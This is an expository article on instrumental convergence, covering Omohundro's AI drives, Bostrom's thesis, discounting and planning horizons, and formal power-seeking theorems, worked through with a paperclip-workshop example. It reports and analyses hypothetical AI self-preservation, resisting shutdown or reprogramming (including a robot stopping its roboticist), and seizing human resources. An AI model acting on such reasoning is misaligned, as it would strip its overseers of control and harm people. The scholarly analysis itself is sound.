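# Instrumental subgoals and postponed payoff in long-horizon AI agents

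## Goals, means and time horizons

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Its best-known statements come from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were writing about advanced AI, though the reasoning applies to anything that plans. An agent that cares about results far in the future may do better by gathering resources and building capacity before pursuing its goal directly. This is called postponement, because the agent gives up payoff now, meaning the realisation of its goal, to get more of it later. People do the same when they train for a job or save for a house. The debate over whether AI systems would also do this uses a small technical vocabulary, mostly from decision theory and reinforcement learning.

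### Final goals and instrumental subgoals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something the agent pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. Suppose a program runs a workshop, and its one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it orders steel wire, getting the wire is an instrumental subgoal, and the program would stop seeking wire if it found a way to make clips without it. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in light of new information. He lists making paperclips, counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever as goals that an artificial agent could have but no human does.

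Saying that the program "wants" clips means that it selects actions by how many clips it predicts they will produce, and implies nothing about feelings. Bostrom similarly uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whatever the ends are.

According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are easy to build, and it allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal.

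If the orthogonality thesis is right, an observer can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. Instrumental convergence would make the system somewhat more predictable, because the observer could guess at its subgoals without knowing its final goal.

### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the workshop program, the number could be the count of clips. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each result of an option by its probability, adds these up, and picks the option with the highest total. Given a choice between 1,400 clips for certain and an even chance of 3,000 clips or none, the program takes the gamble because its expected utility is 1,500. A maximiser that gained less utility from each additional clip than from the one before might refuse.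 The term covers any agent that chooses this way, whatever it values.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback spread over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the basic loop, in which the agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the total future reward an agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

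Much of the mathematics deals with a simpler setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward signal, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of what comes next. It is called "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there. The workshop fits this description if the state records how many machines are running, how far along construction of another is, and how many days remain before the workshop closes. The state must include the remaining days because two workshops that differ only in their closing dates may call for different actions.

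Leike points out that this picture assumes the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through its actions, much as a chess program stands outside the board. The assumption matters for survival because a robot in the real world is part of its environment, and other things in that environment can break it or switch it off.

Reward serves as the final goal in these models. The formalism does not settle whether a system trained with rewards ends up wanting reward, or wanting anything in the sense above.

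### A second machine

Suppose the workshop has one machine, which makes 100 paperclips a day. The program can halt production for five days and build a second machine just like the first. There is room for two and no more, nothing breaks down, and the workshop closes after T days. Without the second machine the total is 100T. With it, two machines run for the T − 5 days that remain after construction, and the total is 200(T − 5). Building is the better plan when

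200(T − 5) > 100T, which simplifies to T > 10.

With T = 8, the program makes 800 clips if it does not build and 600 if it does. With T = 30, it makes 3,000 if it does not build and 5,000 if it does. The two options break even on day 10, because the program is 500 clips behind after five days of construction and then recovers 100 a day.

The final goal is the same in both cases. Only the time left to collect the payoff differs, and that is why the second machine is a waste in one case and the best available choice in the other. The calculation doesn't depend on the product being paperclips. A program that wanted drawing pins, with a machine of the same speed and cost, would reach the same break-even point, and an observer on day three would see both programs doing the same thing and neither making paperclips or pins. A general treatment of investment also has to include growth rates and the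 risk of losing what the agent has built.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

Many models have no fixed end point and instead use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A reward t steps away is therefore worth γ to the power t times as much as the same reward now. A reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003 times as much at γ = 0.9 and about 0.37 times as much at γ = 0.99.

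The weights on all steps, 1 + γ + γ² and so on without end, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The usual rule of thumb takes this sum as the agent's effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead it looks. But at γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step. Leike's stricter definition lets one choose a small fraction, say 1 per cent, and takes the effective horizon to be the number of steps after which no more than that fraction of the weight remains.

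| Discount factor | Present worth of a reward of 1, 100 steps away | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps until at most 1% of the weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

Small changes in γ near 1 therefore change the time horizon greatly. The horizon also depends on the length of a step. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day looks about three months ahead, while one with γ = 0.99 per second looks less than two minutes ahead.

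A technical reason to discount rewards is that their sum may otherwise be infinite. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) mentions another reason, which is that discounting can account for the chance that the agent does not survive to collect its rewards. If the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step, and cares about nothing afterwards, it should weight rewards as above. On this reading, 1 − γ is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the agent is stopped or loses what it has built, and 1/(1 − γ) is its expected lifetime in steps. Plain impatience leads to the same arithmetic, but it is part of the agent's preferences, while a hazard is a fact about its surroundings that the agent may be able to change.

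### Deadlines, moving horizons and no horizon

A discount factor gives rewards gradually less weight the further they are in the future. Lattimore and Hutter also describe agents that ignore rewards beyond a sharp cut-off, and for these agents it matters a good deal where the cut-off falls.

An agent with a fixed deadline counts every reward in full until the deadline and none after it. In the workshop that closes on day 30, building yields more clips than not building when 11 days are left (1,200 against 1,100), but fewer when nine are left (800 against 900). The advantage of investing disappears as the deadline approaches, and the program can predict this from the first day.

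With a moving horizon, the agent always looks the same distance ahead. An agent that counts only the next 30 days still has 30 days ahead of it each morning for as long as it runs, so its reason for building does not weaken as time passes.

An agent with no horizon counts all future rewards equally. Adding up the rewards then can't show which plan is better, because one machine running forever and two machines running forever both produce infinitely many clips, even though the two-machine plan pulls further ahead every day after the tenth. Lattimore and Hutter address this by admitting only environments in which the expected remaining reward shrinks towards zero. The agent itself has no preference for sooner over later, so any risk in waiting has to come from the environment.

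Fixed deadlines, constant discount factors and moving horizons differ most clearly in time consistency. An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to act on it. Many people are not. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they take $100 that day over $110 the next. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as it ages. A fixed deadline meets this condition. A constant discount factor does too, and it is the only such scheme among those that depend purely on the length of the delay. A moving 30-day horizon does not meet it, because a reward 31 days away counts for nothing today and in full tomorrow.

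Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the harm a moving horizon can do with an agent that looks only two steps ahead. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step and collect 2/3, so it waits. At the next step it can collect 2/3 immediately or 3/4 one step later, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never collects anything, although at every step it plans to collect at the next. The environment is contrived to produce this result. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have moving horizons, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious trouble of this sort seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

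### Planning horizon and task horizon

Deadlines, moving horizons and discount factors all set an agent's planning horizon, which is how far into the future results still count in its choices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons" that measure what a model can do. "Task horizon" is the better name for METR's measure because it avoids confusion with the planning horizon.

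METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's task horizon is measured. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A task horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the expert, so the horizon does not measure how long the model works, let alone how far ahead it cares about results.

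The measure is also imprecise. In a note on its limits, METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The note adds that task horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in mid-2026. Its November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable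 Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

In the workshop example, the two horizons can differ. A program that counts results 30 days ahead but cannot assemble a machine will keep making 100 clips a day. A program that can assemble one in the usual five days but counts only the coming week has no reason to do so, because it would end the week with 400 clips instead of 700. An agent must be able to do the longer task and also give weight to later results before it will postpone payoff, and a rising task horizon is evidence only of the ability.

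### The questions in dispute

Omohundro and Bostrom hold that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources. Several authors have tried to turn this into a theorem about power. Power loosely means an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, but the precise definition differs between theorems. For which goals and environments do such theorems hold? If resources would be useful to an agent, will it necessarily pursue them? And are AI systems maximisers with long planning horizons, or does their training tend to produce something else?

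Even for an agent that fits the description perfectly, another question is how large the return on an investment must be, and how low the hazard, for building first to be the better choice. The workshop had room for only two machines. With more room, the same reasoning might favour a third and a fourth, and it is unclear when, if ever, the agent would start making paperclips. It is also an open question whether present AI systems can give up an early gain for a larger one later, and whether they gather resources without being asked.

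## Omohundro and Bostrom: almost any goal is served by more resources

The best-known early statement of the case is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a short conference paper posted online in November 2007 and published the following February. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, keep themselves running and acquire resources, whether or not anyone programmed them to. He calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Designers can therefore build a system that lacks a drive, but only if they take steps to prevent it.

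Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as a thesis about what agents have reason to do, with more conditions. Omohundro and Bostrom both reason informally from what would help an agent with a given goal, and attempts to prove the idea came later.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that, unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot doesn't need to be hostile to do this, because its utility function counts chess games and gives no weight to harming people.

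Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, briefly explains the reasoning behind each drive. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He says it makes no difference whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A robot that finds a better chess algorithm will play better in every later game, which makes the change very valuable to it. But a mistake would last just as long, and a change that subtly altered the robot's goals could make its whole future bad by its present standards. The robot therefore has reason to study its own design before it changes anything, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions of it will make changes that serve them. He thinks designers would fail if they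 tried to forbid self-improvement. A system with a reason to improve would try to get around any barrier protecting its code, and if it had a built-in aversion to editing itself, it could build a second agent to run the improved program.

Stating goals explicitly leads to the drive towards rationality. A robot that values both chess and checkers has to decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other, and a utility function specifies that trade-off. Omohundro appeals to the expected-utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann. On his reading, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for one trip after another and never end up better off by its own standards. Business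 competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving system can look for all of its irrationalities in advance, and Omohundro expects it to remove any that don't take too many resources to fix.

Bostrom gives this argument less weight. He considers an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a bookmaker can offer it bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. If the agent doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or never bets, these beliefs do it little harm, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

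The next drive is to preserve the utility function. An agent that loves books has every reason not to become an agent that burns them, because the later agent would work against what the present one values. The present utility function does the judging, and by its standards almost any replacement looks worse. Omohundro allows exceptions, all of which arise because the machine stores its utility function physically:

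- An agent might have a contrived utility function that rewards it for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero.
- The function might take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it does not expect to use.
- An agent in a conflict might add a taste for costly retaliation to its utility function and let its opponents see the change, in order to deter them. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

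In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds systems that might accept a change of goals to avoid something worse. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

Systems also have reason to protect the way they measure success. If a designer tells the robot to maximise the number in an internal register of games won, it can raise the number and stop playing. Omohundro compares this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. A robot whose utility function refers to games won in the world gains nothing by falsifying the register.

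Self-protection is the easiest of these subgoals to argue for. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a robot that wants to play chess should try to stay on. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very intelligent adults kept arguing forcefully against it. According to the 2013 restatement, the robot would harden its hardware and keep copies of its data in several places. If it believed that a roboticist would keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to stop the roboticist permanently.

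Finally, the robot would acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro holds that more of the basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter) helps with almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Efficient use means dividing resources among the system's parts so that the last unit given to each part adds the same expected utility. If another dollar spent on wire yields three more paperclips and another dollar spent on maintenance yields one, the workshop program should move money from maintenance to wire until the yields are equal. In the earlier *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro also counted creativity as a drive.

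### Bostrom's thesis and its conditions

Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering but avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge that a person feels and may resist by willpower. He means reasons like those people have for filing a tax return. Hardly anyone feels an urge to file, but not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want. Hibbard (2014) also objects to the vocabulary. He argues that an expected-utility maximiser has only one goal, so what others call its instrumental goals are really "unintended instrumental actions".

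Bostrom argues that achieving certain subgoals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different final goals and in many situations. He infers that these subgoals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He mainly discusses a superintelligent agent, one that reasons about means far better than any human, because such an agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He also cautions that an observer may fail to predict the agent's methods, since it may pursue a familiar subgoal in ways no human would think of.

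Bostrom's list has five categories, beginning with self-preservation. Here he assumes that the agent's final goal extends into the future and that the agent will be able to help achieve it if it still exists. Such an agent can have a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose task is to fetch the coffee. It "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay in working order even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

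The philosopher John Danaher discusses the corresponding chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in an article for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology. He notes that survival is useful to an agent only until it has achieved its goal, or until it is certain that the goal requires its own destruction. Russell and his collaborators have also described a machine that lacks the usual incentive to resist being switched off. It accepts being switched off because it is uncertain what its human user wants and assumes that the user knows best.

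The second category is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. Bostrom considers it more fundamental than survival for software agents, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine. The loss of one copy may matter little to the goal as long as some other agent still pursues it. He lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals anyway:

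- It may need others to trust it, so it adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets them verify the change.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It may already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is likely to be worth.

People do something similar when they decide to have a child and expect to come to value the child for its own sake. Danaher doubts the first case because he thinks an agent that needed trust would keep its old goals and hide them. He also sees a tension in Bostrom's position, because the warnings about dangerous AI seem to assume stable goals. Whether agents would keep their goals over long periods is disputed.

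Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement is a useful subgoal because better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions. But an agent may not need knowledge if it has reliable expert advice, and learning takes time, effort and storage. He mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is about to become the first superintelligence would value enhancement very highly, because it could give the agent a decisive advantage over everyone else.

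Technological perfection, the fourth category, means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into things the agent values. The agent has to weigh the benefits against the resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and integrate it with what it already has. Whether a technology is desirable also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected their skills to lose value may have had good reason to oppose them.

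Bostrom expects a singleton, his term for a superintelligent agent that faces no serious opposition, to have the strongest interest in technology, but he gives reasons why it might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, or discount the future so steeply that the investment is not worthwhile. It might have a final goal that rules the technology out, or have made a binding commitment against it. It might also expect the technology to threaten its stability, as weapons that would help rebels might threaten a world government.

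### Why a modest goal can call for large resources

The fifth category is resource acquisition. Bostrom observes that people gather far more than they need to live on, much of it for status. A superintelligence without rivals would lack that motive, but he argues that it would still have reason to acquire more than the computers it needs to run on, because the value of extra resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. The agent could turn them into computers on which it thinks faster and runs for longer, or into backups and defences that keep it safe.

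The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentioned it on a mailing list in March 2003, and Bostrom used it the same year in his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The goal has no upper limit, so every additional tonne of matter is useful. People are an obstacle because they might switch the agent off, and their bodies contain atoms that could go into paperclips. Bostrom uses the example to show what can follow from giving a very capable system a goal that leaves out human values. He doesn't expect this particular event to happen.

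A goal to make as many paperclips as possible has no upper limit. More surprisingly, resources can also be useful for a goal that does have one. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build larger computers. A single proof would achieve the program's goal, but finding one might require a great deal of computation.

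Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it may still have miscounted, or one clip may fail the specification. An expected-utility maximiser can use more resources to reduce the chance of error by checking repeatedly. Suppose that chance is 1 in 100 and each check removes nine-tenths of what remains. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent with no better use for its resources would never stop checking.

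That result depends on Bostrom's stated assumption that acquiring and using the resources has no relevant cost to the agent. If success is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.0001, the agent should stop after the second check. The example shows that even a very small cost can limit what an agent will use, while a limited goal does not do so by itself.

Bostrom argues that a technologically mature agent could acquire more resources with very little effort by using von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair themselves and make copies of themselves from material they find. Once the agent had built and launched one working probe, the copies could spread through much of the observable universe without further effort from the agent. Expansion would then be worthwhile even for small returns. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers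 that work out how best to arrange the planet, and defences to keep it safe.

The argument is much weaker for an agent that lacks this technology. Bostrom says that such an agent may often find that gathering more resources isn't worthwhile. The same may be true of an agent with equally powerful competitors, and one that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that a superintelligence that cannot rule out the existence of others faces strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands, and that these may qualify the thesis in important ways.

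### Which subgoals postpone payoff

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom classifies the subgoals by how they affect payoff over time. Omohundro comes closest when he writes about efficiency. Making an improvement uses resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so the system gains more by making it sooner. He says much the same of resources, which an agent can use for longer if it acquires them earlier. Acquiring them early also brings a first-mover advantage, because the first agent to get a resource can keep others from using it.

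In the workshop that closes after 30 days, the program makes 5,000 clips if it starts building the second machine immediately. If it waits ten days, it makes 4,000. If it waits twenty, it makes 3,000, the same as if it had never built the machine. Each day of delay reduces the total by 100 clips. When an investment is worth making under these conditions, the agent should make it first and collect the payoff afterwards, so its plan begins with the postponement.

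Self-protection, by contrast, preserves output that the agent already expected. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner will permanently switch off the one-machine workshop after day 10. Shutdown would lose 20 days of output, or 2,000 clips, so the expected loss is 400 clips. Each day of halted production loses 100 clips, so the program would gain by halting for less than four days at the start if that made shutdown impossible. Even a perfect precaution could not raise the total above the 3,000 clips that one machine makes in 30 days.

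| Subgoal | What the agent gives up now | What it gets later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, better technology, efficiency | Time and materials it could have used for its goal | More output from the same resources for as long as it runs |
| Acquiring resources | The cost of obtaining them, including any conflict with their owners | More output, for longer if it acquires them early |
| Self-protection | The cost of backups, defences and other precautions | A better chance of the output it already expected |
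| Preserving its final goal | Usually little beyond refusing or guarding against changes | Future actions that still serve its present goal |
| Coherent beliefs and preferences | Effort spent finding and correcting errors | Fewer avoidable losses, if anyone would exploit the errors |

An agent that has invested but not yet collected the returns has more to lose from interruption, and so more reason to guard against it. If the program has built its second machine by day 5, it would lose 4,000 clips instead of 2,000 from a shutdown after day 10, and the same 20 per cent risk would mean an expected loss of 800 clips.

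Discounting makes later returns worth less, and Bostrom considers in a footnote whether it would eventually make further expansion pointless. An expanding sphere of probes gains volume roughly as the cube of time. Exponential discounting shrinks the value of later resources faster than the sphere grows, so resources gained in the very distant future are worth almost nothing today. But today's value of the cost of obtaining them shrinks as well. Suppose a probe costs c at launch and brings back resources worth b after a delay of d steps. If the agent launches it t steps from now, its net present value is

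γᵗ(γᵈb − c).

The factor γᵗ makes this number smaller as t grows but cannot turn a gain into a loss. If a probe is worth sending today, another with the same cost, return and delay will be worth sending in 100 million years. A steep discount rate can prevent expansion by making γᵈb smaller than c, but it does so from the start. The footnote explains why continued expansion can remain worthwhile, but not when an agent would switch from expanding to using its resources for its final goal.

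Subgoals can also change suddenly, because an agent holds them only while they are useful. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because this gets more digits calculated. If it expected more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, though its final goal would be unchanged. He concludes that a long record of good behaviour is a poor guarantee of future good behaviour if the agent has only instrumental reasons for it.

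### Being useful and being pursued

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. The second predicts that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. The first claim is about goals and environments, and it could be true even if nobody ever built such an agent.

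The workshop that closes after eight days shows how the two can differ. If someone gave the program a second machine on the first morning, it would make 1,600 clips instead of 800. But if the program spent five days building one, it would make only 600. The program is a perfect maximiser with exact information about how useful the machine would be, so it doesn't build one.

To conclude that an agent will pursue resources because they are useful to it, one must also assume that it chooses actions by their consequences, that it notices the opportunity and can take it, that the gain outweighs what it gives up, and that none of its other goals stands in the way. Bostrom covers some of these assumptions by considering a superintelligence, which would notice more opportunities and give up less to exploit them, and covers more with his caveats about competition and what the agent must give up. He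 introduces the thesis by saying that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue these subgoals, but he writes the weaker "many" in the thesis itself. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will appear unless someone counteracts it, and in his talk he makes this claim about almost every sufficiently powerful AI system.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, accepts that the behaviour he describes is very generic, in the sense that only unusual or specially designed goals would safely rule it out. But it finds that showing AI systems in general would have these drives requires more assumptions, and it offers humans as possible counterexamples. If an AI could have any motivation a human can have, the argument should apply to humans too. Yet people are not expected-utility maximisers, and they don't often try to become more rational. Financial traders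 may come closest to behaving this way, but only at work.

The comparison counts against the idea that any intelligent creature with goals will show the drives strongly. It is weaker evidence about the systems Omohundro had in mind, because they can redesign themselves and people mostly cannot. Bostrom would also expect people to show weaker drives, since they can often rely on the expertise of others and learning takes time and effort. Other critics reject the inference that if something would be useful to an agent, the agent will pursue it.

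## The mathematical case for convergence

Since Omohundro and Bostrom wrote, several researchers have proved similar claims in mathematical models. A proof establishes what follows from a model's assumptions, so any remaining disagreement is about whether real agents and environments satisfy those assumptions. The assumptions about time matter a good deal for postponement, because in some models an agent loses nothing by waiting.

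### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each step, an agent allocates resources from a pool to the regions, and the amount it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. Each action changes the region's state and returns more or fewer resources than the agent put in, which go back into the pool for the next step.

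Resources here include any technology that lets the agent turn other resources into something more useful. The model can represent space travel by making all the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until the agent has spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds these up. It then chooses the sequence of actions, of any length, that leads to the highest total. An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. Suppose the paperclip program values only the clips in its workshop. It is then indifferent to the neighbour's yard, which is another region, so whatever it does there can only be a means to something in the workshop.

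Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a cheap lunch as a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it uses and some action yields new ones. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region and could use the new resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Suppose also that the cheap lunch ties up only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves idle. Then every optimal plan takes new resources from the region, because a plan that leaves the region alone misses the improvement elsewhere and gains nothing in the region itself.

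A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose the program can make 1,000 clips without the yard and 1,300 with wire from it. The theorem guarantees that the program will still take wire from the yard if differences in the yard's state are worth at most 200 clips to it, but not if they are worth as much as 400.

These theorems establish only that the agent takes something, but a toy example called the Bit Universe shows how it can take nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It tries to get as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about the workshop but not the yard. If the yard is 1, 0, 1 and the workshop is 0, 0, 0, the agent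 burns all three bits in the yard and uses the energy to turn the workshop into 1, 1, 1.

More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all of an unvalued region's bits, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. If the agent gives the region some weight, it sets the region's bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In either case, anyone who lived there and wanted a different pattern would lose it.

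Delay does not reduce utility in this model, because only the final state has utility and there is no discount factor. An agent that burns all three bits in the yard before flipping anything does as well as one that starts flipping after the first burn. By contrast, the workshop closed after eight days, which left too little time for a second machine to repay its cost.

The definition of a cheap lunch also leaves out most of what an agent must give up at the start of an investment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the term with solar panels, which take energy to produce and later return it. Formally, though, every action must return at least what went into it, so a plan that runs down the agent's stock for several steps and then refills it doesn't qualify. The theorems therefore apply to resources that the agent can take while giving up almost nothing. They don't determine when it is worth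 giving up more at first to gain resources later, which depends on growth rates and risks that the model leaves unspecified.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that, in practice, an agent would gain from stripping Earth of its resources. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre holds roughly another 100 million joules of chemical energy. They add that richer sources in space would not protect Earth, because an agent could use both. Anyone who expects the agent to leave Earth alone has to show that taking Earth's resources would use up more than it yields. This reasoning fits an agent that can act in every region at once, like the one in the model. An agent with limited time or equipment might gain more by using all of it on the richer source.

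### Trade or force

People might offer an agent resources in exchange for its services. Waser and Hall had argued earlier that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents would behave ethically to benefit from them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent trades only as long as it gains more that way than by taking the resources. They accept that trade may be the easiest course for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But they predict that a machine would rearrange the places where people live if it could gain far more by doing so and nobody could stop it. *New paper*, a summary from MIRI, the research institute to which both belonged, attaches a similar condition to taking resources in general: they must be worth more than the resources used to extract them.

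Conflict may consume a lot of resources, and the law can affect how much trade is worth. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Current law lets the company that owns such a system switch it off or reprogram it, and the company has reason to do so if a replacement would serve its goals better. The system therefore has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

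A treaty would not solve the problem, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would help, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. They propose letting AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. People might then trade computing power for a cure for one type of cancer. Courts can enforce agreements of this size, and both parties gain from each one. A party that destroyed its trading partner would lose the gains from all later agreements. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would remove the risk of conflict.

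Whether an agent prefers trade to seizure can depend on its patience, measured by the discount factor γ. Suppose trade yields 5 units of resources at every step, while seizing human property yields 100 units once and ends all trade. Trade is worth 50 units at γ = 0.9, so the agent seizes the property, but 500 units at γ = 0.99, so it keeps trading.

But suppose the agent could run the property alone and get 6 units at every step, after losing 50 units in a conflict. At γ = 0.9, trade is worth 50 units and seizure 10. At γ = 0.99, trade is worth 500 and seizure 550. A long planning horizon therefore favours trade only if people contribute more than the agent could obtain without them. Salib and Goldstein think people may do so for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems become better than people at every valuable task, they may still gain by leaving people the tasks where the AI systems'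 advantage is smallest.

### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do without a separate notion of resources. They work with finite Markov decision processes, and a goal in their model is a reward function that gives each state a reward. The power of a state is how well an agent that starts there can do, averaged over many possible goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

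power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for state s. V*(s, γ) is the state's optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from s onwards. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for starting in s and can't influence it. The discount weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

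Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the state with no exit were the only one that ever had a reward, it would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

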